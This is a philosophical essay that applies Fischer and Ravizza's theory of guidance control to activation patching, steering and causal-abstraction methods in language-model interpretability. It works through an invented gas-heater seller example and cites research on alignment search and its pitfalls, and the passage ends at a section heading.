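# Do activation patching and steering test how the same agent would have behaved?

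## Prompt changes, activation changes and guidance control

Activation patching and steering are techniques for changing a neural network's internal state while it runs and recording what it then does. Researchers use them mostly on language models, the networks behind chat assistants, to find out which internal states produce a given behaviour. They often take the results to show how the same model would have behaved if it had faced a different reason. Philosophers have long asked the same kind of question about people when deciding whether someone is morally responsible for an action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that the answer bears on what a person actually did only if the process that produced the actual behaviour also operates in the imagined case. It is unclear whether patching and steering meet this condition.

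A shop might use a language model to sell second-hand goods. A buyer asks the model whether anything is wrong with a used gas heater. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, contains the shop's instructions, some notes on the stock and the buyer's question. In one version, the notes include a sentence about the heater having leaked carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill. The other version replaces it with a sentence of the same length about a scratched casing and is otherwise identical. The model then either warns the buyer or sells the heater without a warning.

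### Inside the heater seller

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do. Training sets the weights and they don't change afterwards, so the heater seller has the same weights whichever version of the notes it receives. Here, "the agent" means the trained model as it acts, with its weights fixed and the shop's instructions in place. The term doesn't imply that the model is morally responsible for anything.

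The network's intermediate results vary from one prompt to the next. The network splits the prompt into words (strictly, pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every word position, using that list and the lists at earlier positions. The last layer produces scores for the next word. The list at a given layer and word position is called an activation. A sentence about carbon monoxide changes the activations at its own words and, through successive layers, at later words, including the last word of the prompt, where the reply begins.

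*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, writes an activation as a vector h of n numbers and calls the n coordinate directions neurons. Individual neurons mostly don't stand for a single thing, such as danger to the buyer or the price. The review gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (the basic units of what it represents) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, made up of many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, activity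 along one direction slightly affects others, which is called interference. If the heater seller represents danger this way, an experimenter who wants to change that representation has to work with a direction rather than a single neuron, and there is some reason to expect that the change will disturb other things too.

The model's computation ends with a score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. Two logits are enough to follow the seller's choice. Suppose a reply beginning with "Yes" leads to a warning, and a reply beginning with "No" leads to a sale without one. The logit difference, d, is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The warning is more likely if d is positive, and the sale without a warning is more likely if d is negative. If we ignore every other word and the model picks its reply at random in proportion to its probabilities, the chance of a warning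 is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The two replies are equally likely when d is zero, and each increase of one in d multiplies the odds of a warning by about 2.7.

### Three tests on the same seller

The numbers for the heater seller are all invented. They show how the tests work and come from no experiment.

The simplest test is to rewrite the prompt. With the scratched casing in the notes, the logit difference is −2.0 and the seller will usually answer "No". With the leak in the notes, it is +3.0 and the seller will nearly always warn. We can call this 5.0-point increase the natural change, because the network produced it by processing an ordinary prompt, with no edits to its activations. Bereska and Gavves class comparisons like this as behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies its inputs and outputs. The method works even when nobody outside the company can inspect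 the model's internals, but they note that it gives little insight into the decision process. If the seller had failed to warn with the leak in its notes, we could not tell from the prompt test alone whether the leak left no trace in the network or left a clear trace that had no effect on the reply.

Activation patching changes the model's internal activations and needs two runs. In the source run, the experimenter gives the seller the prompt with the leak and stores its activations. In the target run, the seller gets the prompt without the leak, and the model runs normally up to a chosen layer. At that layer and a chosen word position (say, the last word of the prompt), the experimenter replaces the activation, which is a list of numbers, with the stored one from the source run. The remaining layers then run with their usual weights. The notes still describe a scratched casing, and the activations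 at all the other positions in that layer still come from those notes, so only one activation there comes from the run in which the heater had leaked.

Suppose the logit difference in the patched run is +2.4. The usual way to report such a result is as the share of the natural change that the patch has recovered:

(patched − without leak) / (with leak − without leak) = (2.4 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.4 / 5 = 0.88

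The significance of the 0.88 share depends on how much the experimenter copied and from where. Copying the activation at the last word position after the final layer gives a share of exactly 1 for any model and any pair of prompts, because the scores for the next word depend only on that activation, so the result is uninformative. A share of 0.88 from a single position partway up the network is informative because it shows that the difference the leak makes at that one place is enough to produce most of its effect on the reply. An experimenter can also copy in the other direction, from the run without the leak into the run with it, and measure how much of the warning goes away. This tests whether the place is necessary for the warning, which the original patch does not test.

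Steering needs no particular source run. The experimenter collects a batch of prompts in which the goods have some hidden danger and a matching batch in which they don't, records the activations at one layer for each, averages the two batches separately and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation, danger) − (mean activation, no danger)

The averaging should cancel out whatever else the prompts are about, such as ladders or toasters, and leave the direction that separates dangerous goods from safe ones. This direction, v, is the steering vector. In the run without the leak, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α is a strength that the experimenter picks. For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons. If the averages are (3, 1) for dangerous goods and (1, 1) for safe ones, then v is (2, 0), and an α of 1.5 moves every steered activation by (3, 0). The arithmetic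 is the same in a real layer, which has thousands of neurons. Bereska and Gavves mention this family of methods under the name representation engineering. The hope is that it could strengthen concepts such as honesty or harmlessness in a model.

Steering brings the heater seller to +3.1, so its share of the natural change is (3.1 − (−2.0)) / 5 = 5.1 / 5 = 1.02. A share above 1 means that steering moved the seller slightly further than the leak would have, not that it imitated the leak better than the patch did. A smaller α would have lowered the share. Patching has no such adjustable strength, because it uses the activation from the source run as is.

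| Run | What the experimenter changes | Logit difference | Chance of a warning | Share of natural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak in the notes | nothing | −2.0 | 12% | 0 |
| Leak in the notes | one sentence of the prompt | +3.0 | 95% | 1 |
| Patched | one activation, copied from the run with the leak | +2.4 | 92% | 0.88 |
| Steered | αv added to activations at one layer | +3.1 | 96% | 1.02 |

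The seller's output is much the same in the last three rows. That may be enough for finding where in the network the leak sentence affects the answer, or for building a seller that warns more often. It is not enough for the what-if reading. Someone who concludes from the patched run that "this seller would warn a buyer if it had reason to" is using that run as evidence about the unpatched seller, which answered "No" about a heater with a scratched casing. This inference requires the patched and unpatched sellers to be alike in the right respect, and the theory of guidance control is an attempt to state what that respect is.

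### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza set out the theory in their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, and both have defended it since. They wrote about human beings, and nobody seems to have applied their account to patching or steering, so whatever it implies about the heater seller is an extension of the theory. The extension uses only their way of examining how an action came about. It can leave open whether a language model is the kind of thing anyone could praise or blame.

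Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two car journeys to separate two kinds of control that people treat as one. In the first, a driver whose car works properly turns right, and could have turned left instead. In the second, the driver turns right in exactly the same way, but the steering has a fault, unknown to the driver, that would have sent the car right even if the driver had tried to go elsewhere. The driver never tries, so the fault has no effect. On both journeys the driver guides the car to the right, which is more than merely causing it to go right, as someone might by sneezing at the wheel. Fischer calls this guidance control. Only the driver of the working car also has the power to make the car go another way, which Fischer calls regulative control. He claims that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

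According to Fischer and Ravizza, guiding an action requires that it come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the agent's own if the agent has taken responsibility for it. Fischer explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly the way in which the action came about, and ordinary practical reasoning is the standard example. Moderate responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, say that the process has to be able to "see" the relevant reasons and respond to them. To find out whether a process has these capacities, one has to look at situations that did not occur.

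The definitions are worth having in full, because a single phrase turns up in both. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, lay them out, a mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if it meets two conditions:

1. There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises that reason.
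2. Taken together, these scenarios make up an understandable pattern of recognition.

Weak reactivity requires that, in at least one of the scenarios from the first condition, the agent recognises the reason and, because of it, decides to do something else and does it. As in the first condition, a scenario counts only if the same kind of mechanism operates in it.

Todd and Tognazzini explain the understandable pattern with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If you would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it at $5 million, with the same kind of mechanism operating, that one scenario makes your mechanism at least weakly receptive. But suppose you would not have recognised any reason to refuse at $6 million. Somebody who can tell that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is too much has not grasped what is wrong with the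 price, and recognising a reason at only one price could be a fluke. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that if nothing makes sense of the gap, you are not morally responsible even for buying the ticket at $50. Some lapses are allowable, since everyone makes mistakes, and Fischer and Ravizza treat how much regularity to demand as a matter of judgement.

Selling a heater with a scratched casing and no warning is like buying the ticket at $50, because the ordinary facts give no strong reason to do anything else. The leak corresponds to the $5 million price. A logit difference of +3.0 with the leak in the notes gives one scenario in which the seller does otherwise, but receptivity requires a range of them. We would also need to test whether the seller warns when the notes mention a cracked burner, a blocked flue, or a previous owner who fell ill in the same room as the heater. A seller that warned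 about a small leak but not a large one would be like the buyer who refuses to pay $5 million but pays $6 million. The same limit applies to all three tests, so one patch with a share of 0.88 still covers only one scenario.

Reactivity is easier to satisfy, because a single scenario is enough. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any of them. This is probably the most disputed claim in the theory. Todd and Tognazzini name Derk Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson among its critics. Alfred Mele also objected, giving the example of Fred, whose fear of leaving his house is so strong that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have left if the house had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza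 (2000) accept that Fred therefore counts as morally responsible for staying at home, but add that he need not be blameworthy for it. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) said he could accept a stronger condition on reactivity, under which responses to very extreme reasons would not necessarily count.

One could also wonder whether a man running from flames makes up his mind in the way he does about weddings. If he doesn't, the fire scenario fails the requirement that the same kind of mechanism be at work, and it shows nothing about Fred's reactivity on the day of the wedding. This worry arises even though only Fred's surroundings have changed, without brain surgery or copied activations. An extreme enough change in circumstances might trigger a different process, and presumably an extreme enough change to a prompt might do so in a language model.

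Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about receptivity. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony recognises that other people's pain, such as Jessica's or Brian's, is a reason not to slap them, but he does not and could not recognise this about yours. His mechanism seems to meet both definitions, since there are many scenarios in which he recognises a reason and at least one in which he acts on it, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for slapping you. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that this pattern is too odd to be understandable, they must also excuse Tony for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. They could insist that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all, but the example can be changed to avoid this reply. Suppose Tony can't recognise anyone's pain as a reason but recognises every other type of reason,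 and is in a situation where pain is the only reason not to slap someone.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer to repair the account by adding a condition that there must be a scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the very reason present in the actual case is present again, and the agent recognises it. This would matter if the leak had been in the heater seller's notes and the seller had still answered "No". Evidence that it warns buyers about frayed cables and sharp edges would not settle whether it could have registered the leak, because it might be blind to gas as Tony is to pain. The case for looking inside the network is strongest here, because the reason is already in the prompt and an experimenter can only reword it or move it to a more prominent place. A patch or a steering vector could perhaps show whether the rest of the network would produce a warning once the leak had registered.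 But Todd and Tognazzini's condition, like the others, requires the seller's own mechanism to be running in that scenario.

### Why the mechanism has to stay fixed

The clause comes from a family of thought experiments that Harry Frankfurt introduced in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He used them to argue against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. *Responsibility and Control*, a 1982 article by Fischer, gives a detailed example. Black, a neurosurgeon, removes a tumour from Jones's brain and secretly leaves a device behind. A computer uses the device to monitor how Jones is going to vote. If Jones shows any inclination to decide for Carter, the computer will make him decide for Reagan, and vote for Reagan. If Jones decides for Reagan by himself, the computer only keeps monitoring, and this is what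 happens.

Frankfurt argued that Jones is as responsible for his vote as he would have been if Black had never touched him, even though Jones could not have done otherwise. Whatever led Jones to vote for Reagan would have led him to do so without the device, so the device does not help explain the vote, and Frankfurt thought it "quite gratuitous" to give it any weight in judging him.

Fischer discusses an objection to the case from Peter van Inwagen, who held that an event with different causes is a different event. On this view, if the computer had stepped in, it would have produced a different vote for Reagan, so Jones could have avoided the particular act of voting that he performed. Fischer thinks this alternative is too slight to be worth having, because Jones does not reach it through his own practical reasoning. That reasoning has been leading him towards Carter, and the computer overrides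 it. Both nevertheless accept that a forced vote would have had a different source from the vote Jones actually cast, so they largely agree on what the imagined sequence reveals about Jones.

A test of whether Jones responds to reasons gives the wrong result if it leaves out the clause about mechanisms. If he learned something terrible about Reagan on the eve of the election, he would begin to lean towards Carter, Black's computer would intervene, and he would still vote for Reagan. The same would happen if he learned something worse. Since no reason would have changed his vote, the test counts him as unresponsive to reasons, even though there was nothing wrong with the way he actually made up his mind. This happens because the test switches partway through from Jones's deliberation to Black's computer. Fischer and Ravizza likewise say that ordinary practical reasoning operates in the actual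 sequence and a manipulation mechanism operates in the alternative one.

The test of how responsive Jones was therefore holds fixed the mechanism that actually produced his vote and asks what it would have done with other reasons. It leaves out the device, which belongs only to the alternative sequence. Fischer thinks that Jones, considered without the device, would presumably have chosen differently in a range of cases where he had good reason to. Cyr and Tognazzini take this to be the reason for separating the agent from the mechanism. Jones could not have voted for Carter, but the reasoning that produced his vote was capable of responding to reasons for voting for Carter, and his responsibility rests on that reasoning. Fischer stresses that the imagined scenarios do not represent options that were open to the agent. They show dispositions of the process that actually occurred, as imagining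 a sugar lump in water shows that the dry lump is soluble. A scenario that runs on a different process shows the dispositions of that other process.

We can give the heater seller an intervener like Black. Suppose the shop's owner, to protect sales, installs a monitor that watches the activations and, whenever they start to favour a warning, adds a steering vector that pushes the reply back to "No". A buyer asks about the heater with the scratched casing, and the seller answers "No" without the monitor intervening. If someone then tested the seller with the monitor on, by putting a leak, a blocked flue or a cracked burner into the notes, they would get "No" each time and might well report that the seller was insensitive to danger. With the monitor off, the logit difference for the leak is +3.0. The run with the monitor off better shows how the seller arrived at its answer to the buyer, because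 the monitor played no part in that answer.

In this story, we treat steering as outside interference and exclude its effects before drawing any conclusion about the seller, whereas researchers running experiments offer those effects as evidence about the model. Both practices may be defensible. A patch or steering vector usually changes some activations partway through the computation, and the later layers then process them with their usual weights, so the intervention does not dictate the reply as Black's computer dictates the vote. But an experimenter put those changes there, and nothing in the notes accounts for them.

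Rewriting the prompt seems much less likely to change the seller's mechanism than editing activations, since it changes only the information the seller has to go on, as a new price does for the concertgoer. But the words "carbon monoxide" might trigger a stock safety notice learned in training, through a process that has little to do with how the seller normally handles a buyer's questions. The prompt test would then have changed the mechanism without anyone touching an activation. Fischer and Ravizza give no detailed criterion for when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and rely on cases that seem clear, such as a voter whose brain is steered by a computer. The heater seller is not a clear case, and whether all these numbers show what it would have done depends on which of the three tests keep its mechanism fixed.

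## The case that patching and steering examine the agent's own mechanism

Patching the heater seller does not change its weights, the shop's instructions or the operations that the later layers perform. The same network also computed the copied activation, from a prompt about a leaking heater. One can therefore argue that the patched seller's warning comes from its own mechanism.

Researchers who patch networks defend the practice in roughly this way, although they write about causal explanation, not responsibility. The most developed defence comes from Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues, who work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model gives a correct account of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes patching, steering and several related techniques in terms of the theory. Geiger,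 Harding and Icard (2025) restate the theory for philosophers in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that explaining behaviour largely means saying what would have happened if things had been different. Fischer and Ravizza also ask what would have happened, but they require the mechanism to stay the same.

The two literatures use "mechanism" differently. In a causal model, a mechanism is the function that computes one variable from the variables before it. Every patch replaces a mechanism in this narrow sense, because it fixes the value of an activation that a function would normally compute. Anyone defending this view therefore has to argue that overriding a single step can leave the same kind of process in place, in Fischer and Ravizza's broader sense.

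The strongest support for this is that an interchange intervention limits the experimenter to values that real inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues define it as setting a variable to the value it would have taken on a different input. Each copied value is therefore natural on its own, though perhaps no prompt would ever produce it together with the rest of the target run.

### Danger or legal duty

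A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if matching changes to the two always have matching results. In symbols:

τ(Run(network, i)) = Run(simple model, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the simple model, and τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model. We should get the same state of the simple model whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the simple model.

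For the heater seller, the simple model could have two variables, danger and legal duty, and predict a warning if at least one is true. To test it, we vary two sentences in the notes. One reports either the carbon monoxide leak or the scratched casing. The other says whether a local rule requiring shops to disclose earlier repairs covers this heater. This makes four prompts, and we suppose that the unpatched seller answers all four as the simple model predicts.

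An interchange intervention swaps only the danger variable. The experimenter picks a target prompt and a source prompt, takes the value of danger from the source and the value of duty from the target, and works out what the simple model would answer. The experimenter then patches the network, copying only the part of the activation thought to encode danger, and reads its answer from the sign of the logit difference. The table again uses invented numbers, and each source in it differs from its target in both danger and duty.

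| Target prompt | Source prompt | Unpatched replies (target, source) | Target after the swap | Predicted reply | Network's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | danger and duty | No, Yes | danger only | Yes | +2.2 |
| duty only | danger only | Yes, Yes | danger and duty | Yes | +3.6 |
| danger only | duty only | Yes, Yes | neither | No | −1.3 |
| danger and duty | neither | Yes, No | duty only | Yes | +1.7 |

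The swap from "duty only" into "danger only" is the most informative. The seller warns the buyer on both prompts, but under the simple model, the swap should make the warning disappear because it removes the danger from a prompt with no legal duty. A patch that did nothing, or one that carried over the source run's whole verdict, would leave the reply at "Yes". A "No" is therefore hard to explain unless the experimenter has moved something that works like danger and left duty alone.

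Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts. Suppose we test 25 pairs for each of the table's four rows, and the network's answer matches the prediction in 24, 25, 16 and 21 cases, in order. The accuracy is 86/100, or 0.86. A patch with no effect would score 0.50, and so would a patch that copied the source's verdict. But a network that always answered "Yes" would score 0.75, because the simple model predicts "Yes" in three of the four rows. The network scores only 0.11 higher than that, and its accuracy on the third row, the most informative one, is only 16/25, or 0.64.

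According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the simple model. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and look only at the answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes the measure for using only the simple model's output and ignoring its variables and how they are connected. Two different accounts of the seller would get the same score if they predicted the same replies.

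### Searching for the danger variable

The experimenter still has to find the part of the activation that encodes danger, which is probably a direction, or a few of them, and not a tidy group of neurons. Distributed alignment search deals with this by rotating the activation into new coordinates, swapping some of the coordinates, and rotating back:

h_new = R⁻¹(K R h_target + S R h_source)

h_target and h_source are the activations at the same layer and word position in the two runs. The rotation R describes an activation in new coordinates without changing lengths or distances. S keeps the first k of these coordinates and sets the others to zero, while K sets the first k to zero and keeps the others. Adding the two pieces therefore gives an activation with k coordinates from the source and the rest from the target. R⁻¹ turns the result back into ordinary neuron values, which the later layers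 process. If k covers every coordinate, the formula gives an ordinary patch of the whole activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their sum encodes danger while their difference (second minus first) encodes everything else. Apart from a scaling factor, a 45-degree rotation gives these two coordinates. The target activation is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source activation is (4, 2), with a sum of 6. If we give the target the source's sum and keep its own difference, we get (2, 4). Neither neuron now has the value it had in either run, even though the sum came from the source run and the difference from the target run.

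The experimenter trains R while keeping the network's weights frozen. For each training pair, the simple model predicts the correct reply after the swap, and gradient descent adjusts R to make that reply more probable by reducing the sum of −log p(predicted reply | target prompt, swap) over all training pairs. The experimenter then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training. The experimenter usually chooses k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k along with the rotation.

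In an early success for the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments on two small problems, one about whether things are equal and the other about whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the apparent single variable for entailment turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words, so the perfect alignment had not settled what the network was representing.

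### Adding months in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" They also asked about weekdays and hours, and gave the model plain sums with numbers up to 100. Without patching, and with steps of at most one full cycle, the model got 82% of the month questions right, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most errors came when the count had to loop back to the start of the cycle.

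They used distributed alignment search to look for the starting point, the size of the step and the answer at the last word position, at successive depths in the network. They trained the search separately for each task and swapped up to 8 coordinates for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and sums. For example, they could take the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". The reply should then be December, two months after October.

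On the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping the starting point or the step succeeded more than 95% of the time just before one block of neurons in layer 18. Immediately after that block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for swapping the answer reached 100%. The model apparently turns the two inputs into an answer at that depth. The pattern was much the same for plain sums, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model works out months by ordinary addition, with August as 8.

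Patching between tasks can test whether the model turns August plus six into 14 and only later turns 14 into February. If it does, a patch from "6+8=" into any month question should produce "February". Patches like this gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. In the other direction, a patch from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. Patches from month questions gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting some replies that were exactly 100 too high, and they never made the model answer a sum with a month.

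When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model gave the wrong month. But when the experimenters patched from wrongly answered questions like this into a sum, the correct total, such as 30, appeared in 63% of cases. The model had often done the addition and then failed to convert the result into a month. This resembles receptivity without reactivity, though only by analogy, because a sum is not a reason for acting. If the heater seller had the leak in its notes but failed to warn of it, a patch of the same design might show whether the seller had registered the danger.

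### Steering has a weaker claim

The steering vector v comes from the network's responses to ordinary prompts, although no prompt produces a steered activation directly. At a strength of 1, steering moves the average for safe goods onto the average for dangerous goods. At a strength of 1.5, it moves the two-neuron average for safe goods from (1, 1) to (4, 1), past the dangerous-goods average of (3, 1), and so exaggerates the natural difference between them.

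A defender of steering can also point to how the effect grows with steering strength. Suppose the heater seller's logit difference is −2.0 without steering, −0.3 at a strength of 0.5, +1.4 at 1 and +3.1 at 1.5. This steady increase suggests that v changes a quantity the network already uses to weigh a warning against a sale, and that no other process takes over as the strength rises. I think this is weak evidence, because a vector that made the word "Yes" more likely, whatever the heater's condition, could produce the same increase.

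Feucht and colleagues ran a steering experiment that is harder to explain in that way. They found their directions using only plain sums, by training simple read-outs to recover the total from the activations. They then used those directions to steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so steering the total to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers shifted towards the chosen targets, even though the directions came from another task. However, they had to use a strength of 10, which made the steered components ten times their original size. They think this may mean that the steered features can't fully override the later computation on their own. The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect the network's answers, but weaker evidence about what the network does at ordinary strengths.

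### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. An experimenter could instead train a much more complicated, non-linear map between the activations and the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without limits on the map, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

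- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

They consider these reasonable for networks in use, though they accept that the second and third can fail. If every prompt to the heater seller leaves a different activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can link each activation to its prompt, and so to whether there was a danger, and store that answer in the coordinates the experimenter will swap. After the swap, it can return an activation that the later layers turn into the predicted reply. Even if the heater seller had merely memorised a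 reply to each prompt, it would still pass as a system that warns "if there is a danger or a legal duty".

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because a proof that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They first used a small network trained to judge whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. The accuracy of rotations dropped substantially in the third layer, while non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

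They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete short stories. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps scored 100% even with randomly initialised models, which could not do the task at all. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because these models break the fifth assumption. In the 410-million-weight model, rotations scored nearly 100% only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

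A random network has learned nothing about names, so much of what produced the right answers must have come from the trained map. Likewise, a high score in guidance control could lead us to credit the heater seller with recognising a danger when the recognition came from the map. The experimenter would be testing the seller together with the map, which plays no part when the seller answers buyers.

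### Keeping the map simple

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. A rotation only turns the axes, so it can't be used to look up a prompt, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply if the maps are linear. But they doubt that anyone has a principled reason for the restriction, because they think there is strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues are more comfortable with linear maps. They say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they acknowledge examples in smaller networks.

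Restricting the maps to linear ones has turned out to offer less protection than it seemed to. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. Suppose one direction in the heater seller's activations records whether an item is made of metal, which has no effect on warnings, and an unrelated direction pushes the reply towards "Yes". A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping in "metal" from another prompt also moves the activation along the "Yes" direction and produces a warning. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the seller warns people about metal.

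They built a case like this with Pythia-1b, using a nonsensical rule that a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule, but they still found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb. Their more worrying case, which a researcher might plausibly believe, involves two-digit addition. They found a map that seemed to locate the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The supposed variable seemed to matter little to the model's accuracy, although they point out that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

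The maps in both cases added a linear transformation of two coordinates to a rotation, which made them slightly more flexible than rotations alone. Plain rotations did not reliably align either variable, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues also proved a version of their result for rotations under stricter conditions. So restricting the map makes a false variable less likely but does not rule it out.

### Testing the map on new cases

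Another reply is that a real variable should keep working in cases the map was not trained on. Geiger and colleagues largely accept the 2025 theorem. They would even say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense when only a very complicated map connects the two, because the map still gives real control over the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances, and a map with little connection to how the system works is unlikely to do so.

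Experiments with the Pythia models give some support for this. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on a set with no names in common, its accuracy was low. Their maps had passed ordinary tests on unseen examples, so holding back some of the data is not enough, and the new cases have to differ in a way that matters. Researchers should freeze a rotation trained on gas leaks and test it on frayed cables and unstable ladders. They should also check that it doesn't change the seller's replies about legal duties.

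*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on how models choose pronouns. A text introduces a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then returns to the technician. A model could choose the next pronoun by retrieving the one used for the technician, by repeating the most recent one, or by following a stereotype about technicians. Alignment search found a set of coordinates for each route, and swapping the values in any set could change the pronoun. The researchers then froze the rotations and tested each one on examples designed to isolate the other routes.

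In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on its own examples and only 0.12 and 0.00 on the others, so it had isolated something distinct. The rotation for remembering the technician's pronoun scored only 0.51 on the examples meant to isolate it, while the stereotype rotation scored 0.70 on those same examples. Trinley and colleagues concluded that, across the models, these two routes behave like one overlapping set of coordinates. High scores on the original training tasks could not have shown this.

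The months experiment meets this standard fairly well. Its maps may have learned some of the task themselves, since swaps of the starting month were over 95% accurate, while the unpatched model gets only 82% of the month questions right. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggested this explanation after linear maps sometimes beat the network's own accuracy. But the patches between tasks are harder to explain this way, because Feucht and colleagues trained the maps for sums and months separately, and nothing in that training rewarded the model for answering "February" after a patch from 6+8.

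All these tests measure how a network behaves while someone is changing it, whereas the what-if reading is about the unpatched agent. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, come closer to testing the unpatched agent. They located causal variables in language models and used them to predict whether the models would answer unfamiliar kinds of input correctly. These predictions were better than ones based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is probably the best evidence that variables found by intervention are informative about a model when nobody is intervening. However, the study predicted whether answers were correct, not whether the models responded to reasons.

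The objection about maps doesn't affect the patch that copied the heater seller's whole activation at one position, because that patch used no trained map. Its share of 0.88 still stands. But a whole activation may already contain the decision to warn, along with any other difference between the two prompts. To find out how the seller responds to danger in particular, the experimenter has to swap danger alone. That normally takes a trained map, and the experimenter then needs evidence that the danger variable was in the network before the map was trained.

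## The case that they put a different mechanism in its place

A critic can accept that patching leaves the heater seller's weights unchanged and still deny that the patched run shows what the seller would have done. The later layers worked as usual, but on an activation the seller had not computed from its own notes. In their 2000 replies to critics, Fischer and Ravizza hold that comparable interference with a person changes the mechanism. They find it "tolerably clear" that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone has implanted by direct manipulation, and from reasoning whose inputs are processed by direct electronic manipulation.

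In neural networks, a patch resembles an implanted input, because the later layers receive a copied activation that nothing in the notes produced. Steering resembles manipulated processing, especially if the experimenter adds the vector at every word of the reply and so alters the computation throughout. The match is rough. A patch also interrupts processing, because an activation halfway up the network is both a result of the layers below and an input to the layers above. A vector added at a single word is more like an implant. These differences hardly affect the argument, since both kinds of interference count as a change of mechanism.

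On this view, the experimenter is like Black, whose computer was ready to override Jones's vote. There are differences, since Black's computer acts only if Jones leans the wrong way and Black wants a particular result, while the experimenter intervenes every time and wants to learn something. But we would learn nothing about Jones's own reasoning from a vote the computer forced, whatever Black's motives were. If patching is similar, the logit difference of +2.4 belongs to a seller with an implant and doesn't show how the original seller would have behaved.

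### Mary and Judith

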